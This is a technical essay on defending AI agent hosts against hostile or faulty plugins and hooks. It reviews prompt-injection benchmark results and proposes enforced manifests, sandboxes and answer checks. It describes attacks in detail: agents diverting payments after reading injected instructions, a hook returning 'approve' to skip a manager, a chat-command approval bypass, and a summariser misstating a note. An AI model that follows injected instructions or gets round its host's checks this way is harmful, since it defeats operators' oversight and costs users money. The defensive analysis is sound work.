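In *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, Alhindi (2026) used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does office tasks while the data it reads contains an attacker's instructions. The agent could either call every function or was restricted by an operating-system kernel that blocked any function the task did not need. The restriction reduced attack success from 48% to 7%. Task completion fell from 46% to 43% under attack and from 68% to 58% without an attack. Both drops in task completion could be due to chance, and the second is based on only 37 tasks. Alhindi took the list of permitted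 functions for each task from the benchmark's own solution, so someone who had to guess in advance would probably permit more functions and stop fewer attacks.

Every attack that got through used functions the task needed. In about half of them, the agent had permission to pay a bill and used it to send money to the attacker. To prevent this, *Progent* (2025) also checks a call's arguments. It reports that attack success on AgentDojo fell from 39.9% to 1.0% with no drop in completed tasks.

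Simpler limits may do nearly as well. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) examines a filter in which a model reads the task and chooses the tools before the agent starts. With this filter, attacks succeeded 6.5% of the time, and the agent completed 69.7% of ordinary tasks, compared with 67.1% without any defence. *Progent* found that such a filter reduced task completion, so the effect probably depends on the model and the tasks.

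Low attack rates can also overstate safety. *NOMOS* (2026) turns written policies into checks on tool calls. With two models, it reduced AgentDojo's attack score on banking tasks from more than 44% to zero. Some hostile instructions still diverted payments to payees the user already knew, but the benchmark did not count these diversions as successful attacks.

#### How far this applies to components

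Most of these experiments assume that the scaffolding is trustworthy and the model has been manipulated. Bouras and colleagues state that their attacker cannot modify the host or its record of permissions. They enforce their limits through a hook that blocks calls, so a hostile component that rewrote a call after the hook had checked it might defeat the whole system.

Alhindi also ran a test that more closely resembles an attack by a malicious component. A script took over the agent's code, as a hostile plugin could, and made every call the attack required. The kernel still stopped 181 of 248 attacks (73%). The other 67 succeeded because the script could call every function the agent needed for its task. A redacting filter inside that agent would have had the same access, even though it needs none of those functions.

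### The comparison that is missing

No published experiment appears to compare the same components with and without enforced control-flow declarations. Research has concentrated on tools. For example, the review of 89 sources by Surapani and colleagues uses the tool call as its basic unit of analysis and lists runtime enforcement among the main unsolved problems.

A few studies come close to a controlled experiment on hook permissions. *SkillGuard* (2026) requires skills to declare permissions in a manifest and blocks anything undeclared, but the permissions it describes cover resources such as files and the network. Joshi tested the rule that no later layer may turn a refusal into an approval, though only in one program. *When Routine Operations Break Architectural Pattern Relationships in LLM Agent Harnesses* (2026) moved a plugin that reviews file edits to different points in OpenCode's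 sequence of checks. At one point, the plugin never received an edit that OpenCode's own settings had already denied. At an earlier point, it received the edit but could not ask the operator, so it had to refuse every doubtful case. Declaring only that the plugin "may deny" would not capture this difference.

Alhindi tested a limit on what one part of a team of invoice-paying agents could pass to the others. A hostile email asked the team to change a supplier's bank account. When a model read the emails and passed on its findings, the team changed the account in 7 of 40 runs. When Alhindi replaced that model with a simple parser that could return only fields such as the invoice number and total, the team never changed the account. This supports fixed output formats for components, but Alhindi replaced the model instead of limiting what it could return.

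A direct test would run the same components on one host, with one model and one set of tasks, under four conditions: no limits, limits on resource access only, enforced control-flow declarations only, and both. Each component would need a working version to measure how much the limits hinder normal use, a faulty version to reproduce failures such as malformed refusals and endless stop hooks, and a hostile version delivered through an update, as in HookPry. Developers who hadn't seen the attacks should write the declarations, because Alhindi's best-case permissions show how easily a test can overstate a defence's effectiveness.

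Some attacks should use only the declared powers, to measure the harm that remains when every declaration is in force. Summarisers are an obvious component to test this way. In *Governance Decay* (2026), an attacker could make a summariser drop a safety rule by filling the conversation with harmless-looking text, which raised one Gemini model's failure rate from 4% to 19%. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) traced 35 failed runs and found that in 29 the agent's mistake followed a specific line in the summary.

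The researchers would need to record completed tasks, delays and guards that failed to load, as well as successful attacks. To detect a fall in task completion from 90% to 85% at the usual thresholds (5% significance and 80% power), they would need about 680 independent runs per condition, roughly nine times as many as Bouras and colleagues had.

The most informative result would be the difference between limiting resource access alone and limiting control flow as well. HookPry's objectives suggest that resource limits would stop most of the attacks that resemble ordinary malware. If adding control-flow declarations prevented little further harm, developers could focus on sandboxes. If it prevented much more, especially wrongful approvals and altered results, that would justify the work of defining and enforcing a contract for every hook.

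## How a declaration can be enforced

Suppose the email company's mail hook declares only the powers to observe and deny, and the host ignores any other answer. If the hook runs inside the host's process, it can still get a refund email past the manager by reading the mail account's password from the host's memory and sending the message itself. In Python or JavaScript, it can also replace the function that checks its answers. A hook that runs as a shell command runs outside the host's process but has all the user's permissions, so it can edit the file where the host keeps its grants.

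A limit on control flow therefore holds only if the host also restricts what the component can reach. The component must not be able to change the host's code, memory, settings or record of grants, or to read credentials that would let it act without the host.

Agents often lack this separation. Pirch and colleagues tested four agents, including one built for security and one that wraps an existing agent in a protected runtime, and all four enforced file access at the same privilege level as the code that processes input. In OpenClaw, a manifest entry lets a plugin's web routes call the Gateway's control functions. OpenClaw describes this entry as an "API hygiene gate", not a sandbox against malicious plugins. That fits its trust model, which, according to GitLab, treats installed plugins as trusted unless they cross some separate boundary.

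Claw Patrol, an open-source gateway between agents and a company's production systems, separates its plugins more strictly. According to Deno, which makes it, the gateway decodes the agent's traffic, adds the real credentials and checks each request against the operator's rules. For example, a rule in *clawpatrol* (2026) stops agents from reading passwords and keys stored in Kubernetes. Plugins add support for new protocols, supply credentials or carry connections. They pose the same problem as hooks in an agent, because they are other people's code in the path of every request.

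### Refusing what nobody declared

The check that takes the least work happens when the host loads a component. The component registers to be called at certain events, and the host compares each registration with the grant. OpenClaw does this for a few kinds of registration. For instance, a plugin's tools must match the list in its manifest, and OpenClaw ignores a hook for external logins that the manifest doesn't list.

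Claw Patrol has a command that starts every configured plugin and checks its declaration before the gateway goes live. According to Claw Patrol's *Plugins*, the command rejects a plugin whose names clash with a built-in type or another plugin. It also catches a misspelt protocol name, which would otherwise make the gateway refuse every request to the affected service.

These checks take little time and catch honest mistakes. They have no effect on code that does its harm without registering for anything.

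### Showing a component only what it needs

A logger that records response times doesn't need the customer's email, and the mail hook needs only the recipients. OpenClaw offers hooks that report the timing of model calls without the text. A plugin without conversation access gets only metadata when a session ends. In incognito sessions, hooks that fire at the end of a run receive its duration and whether it succeeded, but no messages.

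The host must also stop one component from changing data that another has already checked, which can happen if the two share one message object. OpenClaw avoids this at the hook that cleans incoming messages by giving each plugin its own copy of the latest version. A host can instead freeze the object, making it read-only, which avoids copying a long history for every component. In JavaScript, freezing an object does not freeze the objects inside it, so the host has to freeze every level.

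Narrow views take some design work, because the host needs an event for each useful selection of data. They also achieve little if the component can get the rest of the data elsewhere. Claude Code gives every hook the location of the conversation file, so removing text from the event would not keep a command hook from reading that text in the file.

### Checking every answer

When a component returns an answer, the host checks that the grant allows that kind of answer and that any new values are within the agreed limits. If either check fails, the host treats the answer as a failure and applies that component's failure rule. These checks are quick, but someone has to write a contract for every event.

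A host can make these contracts easier to enforce by limiting what each component can return or change. The redacting filter could return only the positions of the card numbers it found, and the host could replace the digits. A faulty filter might then hide too much or too little, but it could not add a sentence. Claw Patrol's *pluginsdk* (2026) similarly lets ordinary credential plugins change only a request's headers. A plugin that has to rewrite the address or body, as some signing methods require, must declare that it does so.

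Claw Patrol plugins also "must not decide allow/deny themselves." A plugin for email would decode a message, describe it in named fields such as the sender, and request a decision from the gateway. The gateway applies the operator's rules, which can include review by a model or a person. If a rule depends on a field that is too long to read in full (over about 1 MiB), the gateway refuses the request.

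Moving the decision to the host protects against a plugin that makes poor decisions, but not against one that misreports what it has decoded, because the host rules on the plugin's description of the request. A hostile database plugin could describe a deletion as a read. It could also ignore a refusal and forward the request, because the plugin handles the connection and nothing in the documented interface makes that connection depend on the ruling.

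The host also has to check permissions on every route to the same action. GitLab's *OpenClaw authorization bypass* (2026) describes a client that had permission to write messages but not to approve commands. OpenClaw correctly refused when the client tried to approve commands directly. But if the client sent a chat message containing "/approve", OpenClaw passed the request to an internal client with higher privileges, which acted as a confused deputy, and the approval went through. A host is less likely to leave such a gap if it sends every approval through one checking function, along with the identity of whoever asked for it.

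### Confining the code

Moving a component into a separate process protects the host's memory, but the process may still have access to the network and all the user's files, as Claude Code's command hooks do. The operating system has to block that access too. A separate process is also easier to stop. When a plugin times out in OpenClaw, the host stops waiting, but the plugin can keep running in the background. If the plugin ran in a separate process, the host could kill it and any programs it had started.

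Claw Patrol runs each external plugin as a sandboxed process that, by default, has no network access of its own. When the plugin needs a connection, it requests one from the gateway, which connects only to destinations the operator has allowed for that service and records every attempt. The plugin receives an open connection, which is close to a capability in Miller's sense, instead of a general right to use the network. But some plugins also receive the secret they use to log in, and a hostile plugin could send that secret to any of its allowed destinations.

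WebAssembly is a format for compiled programs that run in their own area of memory and reach the outside only through functions the host supplies. clawft, a plugin library for AI assistants, sets default ceilings for such a program:

- one billion units of fuel per call (a budget that running instructions use up)
- 16 MB of memory
- 30 seconds of running time
- ten web requests a minute

The first three stop a runaway component from tying up the machine. The limit on web requests is much less effective against theft, since one request can carry thousands of card numbers. The main drawback is for authors, who have to compile their code for WebAssembly and may find that some libraries don't work there. They would also have to rewrite any existing hook written as a shell script.

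A hardened JavaScript compartment runs the component in the host's process but freezes JavaScript's built-in objects and gives the component only the names the host chooses. This removes Miller's magic names, and the host can call the component without sending messages between processes. But an endless loop in the component will hang the whole agent, and a flaw in the JavaScript engine could expose everything. Compartments therefore suit small filters and routers better than code from an unknown author.

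| Layer | What it stops | What gets past it | Main cost |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Refuse undeclared registrations | A component at an event nobody reviewed | Harm that needs no registration | Keeping the manifest up to date |
| Pass limited copies or frozen objects | Needless exposure, and edits after a check | Reading the same data from memory or disk | More events to design |
| Check every answer | Undeclared approvals, jumps and edits | Permitted answers with a harmful meaning | A contract for every event |
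| Sandboxed process | Access to the host's memory, files and network | Misuse of what the host granted | Messages between processes, and sandbox rules for each operating system |
| WebAssembly | The same, plus runaway computation | Misuse of the functions the host supplies | Recompiling or rewriting components |
| Hardened JavaScript compartment | Access to anything the host did not supply | Endless loops, and flaws in the engine | Works only for JavaScript, and not with every library |

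The delay from running a component in a separate process depends on how often the host calls it. If each call added 5 milliseconds, 20 calls in a turn would add 0.1 seconds, which a customer waiting for an email would not notice. But a filter that checked each of 500 fragments of a reply as the model produced them would add 2.5 seconds, so the host would do better to send it larger pieces.

Some setups put one sandbox around the whole agent. Apache Magpie's *secure agent setup* does this for an agent called Goose. The sandbox protects the rest of the machine, but every component inside it still has the same access.

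*Security Firewall for Agents* (Dahl, 2026) explains why Deno puts its checks entirely outside the agent. A program started by an agent could send database traffic through a Kubernetes connection, where controls on the agent's tools would miss it. A network gateway can inspect that traffic whichever component sent it, but it cannot inspect decisions made inside the agent. If an approver wrongly releases a refund email, the gateway cannot distinguish it from any other email to a listed customer unless the company repeats its rule about money at the gateway.

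### Keeping the grant tied to the code

A component's code can change after an operator grants it permissions. To detect changes, the host can store a hash of the component's files with the grant. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a file. The host recalculates it each time it loads the component, which would expose a swap like the one in Plugin4Shell. The hash has to cover scripts and dependencies as well as the manifest. A component that downloads more code while running would still escape the check unless the host blocked the download.

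Other programs use similar bindings. OpenClaw's release notes list a fix that ties automatic review of a command to that exact command. Deno's *approve-scripts* requires developers to approve a package's installation scripts before they run, because such scripts can execute code before anyone uses the package.

#### Showing what changed

A host can avoid a prompt for every new hash by comparing a plugin's old permissions with its new ones and, like Chrome, asking only about additions. clawft has a function that lists any web addresses, files, environment variables or shell access that an update requests beyond the plugin's existing approval.

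The function does not compare the plugin's roles, which the manifest lists separately. A clawft plugin can supply a tool, and it can also act as a stage in the agent's pipeline, where it helps process the agent's messages. If an update turned a tool into a pipeline stage and kept the same files and addresses, the function would report no new permissions. The operator would miss a change that matters more to the agent's behaviour than a second web address. The function also compares permissions literally, so it counts an update that narrows access from every address to a single one as a new request.

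A useful notice for the email company would describe the change in terms of the company's own work: "The history summariser now also requests permission to approve outgoing mail."

#### Holding new powers

Claw Patrol handles low-risk and high-risk permissions differently. When it first loads a plugin, it records the network access the plugin requests in a lockfile, without asking the operator. If a later version requests more, Claw Patrol blocks it and gives a warning. This approach, called trust on first use, catches later increases in requested access but accepts whatever the first version requested.

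A plugin can also declare itself privileged, meaning it needs full access to the machine, for example to run other programs or read the user's cloud settings. Claw Patrol keeps such a plugin switched off until the operator approves it, and requires approval again after every upgrade, even if the declaration hasn't changed. This makes sense because new code with full access could do anything. An agent host could apply the same rule to the powers to approve and to extend.

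OpenClaw also records consent to a plugin's declared permissions. OpenClaw's *Plugins CLI* lists an option that accepts them when someone installs, enables or reloads a plugin. If a company's installation script always includes that option, the permissions will be accepted without anyone looking at them.

Holding an update back also has drawbacks. oleksiilevzhynskyi (2025), in *Allow to change permissions behavior on extension's update*, complains that a browser extension usually loses most of its active users when it is disabled until users accept its new permissions. The proposal would let the update install without the new permission, which the extension could request later when the user needs it. For a guard, this would keep the existing protection running, but it would not help if the new version could not work without the new permission.

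A comment in Atlassian's *Future of Forge versioning* suggests giving administrators about 14 days to review an update while the old version keeps running with its old permissions. After that, the app would be disabled or upgraded, depending on the administrator's settings. But if the update also fixes a security flaw, the company stays exposed to that flaw during the review. Developers can avoid this by releasing security fixes separately from updates that need new permissions.

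An operator sometimes needs to withdraw a grant. Kelvin's *Plugin System*, from a small agent project, lists a loader that can revoke a publisher and pin a plugin to one version. Revocation would have been the quickest defence for Cyberhaven's customers, because the hijacked extension mostly used permissions it already had. Li and colleagues' derived 0% success rate for HookPry likewise applies only to attacks that need a new hook, not to those that misuse an existing grant.

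### Manifests for the email agent

Short manifests for the email company's four components might look like this:

```yaml
redacting-filter:
  runs: when text enters the conversation
  sees: that text
  powers: [rewrite]
  limits: mark card numbers for the host to mask
  access: none
  if it fails: hold the text

model-router:
  runs: before each model call
  sees: the latest customer message
  powers: [observe, route]
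  limits: choose cheap-model or strong-model
  access: none
  if it fails: use strong-model

outgoing-mail-hook:
  runs: before send-email
  sees: recipients
  powers: [observe, deny]
  limits: send-email only
  access: read the address list, keep one counter
  if it fails: refuse to send

history-summariser:
  runs: when the history is too long
  sees: old messages
  powers: [rewrite]
  limits: replace old messages, up to 2,000 words
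  access: one connection to cheap-model
  if it fails: keep the history, or end the turn if it will not fit
```

The company keeps its grants in a separate file that none of the components can write to. Each entry contains the approved manifest and the hash of the code. An attacker who replaced the summariser's manifest would therefore change only the request.

The lines on failure differ because the components do different jobs. If the router crashes, the agent can use the stronger model at a slightly higher cost, but if the mail hook crashes, outgoing mail has to stop.

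#### An allowed choice and a refused approval

A customer disputes a charge, and the host passes her message to the router. The router returns "strong-model". The host confirms that the router's grant includes routing and that this name is one of the two the router may choose. The host then calls the model with its own key, which the router never sees.

Later, an attacker takes over the mail hook's code through an update that somehow has a valid hash in the company's file. The agent drafts an email promising a refund, and the company's rule requires a manager to approve it.

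1. The host freezes the draft and sends the hook the recipients.
2. The hook returns "approve", hoping to skip the manager.
3. The host finds that the grant covers only observing and denying. It treats the answer as a failure, refuses to send the email and records why.
4. The hook tries to send the email itself. Its process has no network access and no copy of the mail password, so the attempt fails.

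The third step limits control flow and the fourth limits resource access. If either were missing, the hook could get the message out. Even with both limits, the hook can keep returning bad answers and stop all of the company's outgoing mail until someone reads the record.

#### A harmful summary that passes every check

Suppose the manager has written a note in the company's ticket system: "Refund one charge. The other was for a separate order." The agent looks up the ticket, and the note becomes part of its history. When the history grows too long, the summariser writes, "The manager approved a refund for the double charge," and leaves out the separate order.

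The summariser ran at the right event, replaced only old messages, stayed under 2,000 words and used only its connection to the cheap model. It therefore passes the host's checks, and the agent refunds both charges. The checks give the same result whether the summariser was hostile or just careless.

Joshi's rule restores standing instructions and the user's typed messages, so it would not bring back this note, which came from a tool. The host could keep the original note where the model can look it up, but there may be nothing to prompt the model to check it. It would be safer for the manager to enter the approved amount in a field that bypasses the summariser and goes straight to the refund tool, which then rejects anything larger. This works for limits that a company can put in a field, but not for a request such as "please don't phone me at work", which may appear once in a long thread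 and which no tool checks.

### Objections from practice

#### Guards that need broad powers

Components that police an agent can cause harm themselves, although a developer could argue that least privilege would weaken them because they may need to see everything and intervene anywhere. ClawHub's *Openclaw Plugin*, an audit on a marketplace for OpenClaw plugins, examines a plugin that sends risky tool calls to an outside service for judgement. When the service returned "CLAMP", meaning that the action should be allowed only in a restricted form, the plugin logged that it was proceeding with constraints and then allowed the original action unchanged. The inputs it sent to the service could also contain secrets. Another audit, OpenClaw's *claw-sentinel*, warns that a plugin for cost control and leak prevention has a set-up routine that edits authorization files, clears pending approvals and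 restarts the gateway.

Most guards need to read a lot but need few permissions to act. OpenClaw's *Plugin permission requests* describes how a plugin can pause a tool call until the user decides, without replacing the host's own approval of commands. Clawnify's *Agent Permissions* describes a guard that answers "allow", "deny" or "ask" and makes no network calls. A guard that can only deny or ask could do most of what these guards do.

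The reply is weaker for a guard that depends on an outside service, because the guard needs both confidential text and a way to send it out. A host can restrict where the guard sends the text but not what the service does with it. Convenience can also make a guard approve more actions. Clawnify's plugin can turn a user's decision into a rule that always allows the action, so one hurried answer may let many later calls through.

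#### Authors who ask for too much

Authors may declare more permissions than they need, as the makers of many Android apps and GitHub workflows did. A host can discourage this by making narrow requests more convenient. In Claw Patrol, a plugin that lists particular destinations can start at once and upgrade freely within that list. But the operator must approve every upgrade to a privileged plugin, so an author who asks for too much will hear complaints from users.

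Tools such as Cisco AI Defense's *plugin scanner* can also report excess permissions. In an optional test, the scanner runs a plugin in a sandbox, records its web requests and fails it if it contacts an undeclared address. The test takes only seconds per plugin, and the plugin may behave differently later. Tests also have a hard time showing that a permission is unnecessary, since a guard may need its permission to deny an action only once a year.

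#### Labels that hide what a component does

A label such as "pipeline stage" or "rewrite" covers both harmless and dangerous components. The manifests above therefore specify the event, the data and a limit. An operator can see that the redacting filter only marks card numbers, whereas "rewrite" alone would also cover inventing an approval from the manager.

More detail makes a manifest harder to read and design. With Claude Code's 33 events and all eight powers, a host would have to consider 264 combinations, although many would make no sense. A good interface would group the common ones into a few types, as eBPF does with its program types. Even a detailed declaration can't rule out harmful free text. "Summarise old messages" is about as exact as the summariser's declaration can be, and it still permits the summary that led to two refunds.

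#### Teams that write their own components

A small team that writes all its own hooks might gain little from enforcement, since it doesn't have to guard against a hostile author. Limits would still catch some of the team's mistakes, such as a hook that returns "accept" after the user has declined a form. The host could catch these mistakes just by checking the hooks' answers, without running anything in a sandbox.

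A team has more reason to sandbox its hooks when they use other people's packages, because even a well-known library can be compromised, as LiteLLM was. For a 30-line hook with no dependencies, though, reading the code is quicker than maintaining a sandbox and gives the team about as much assurance. A host should let the team write one line in a manifest for such a hook and reserve process isolation for plugins the team downloads.
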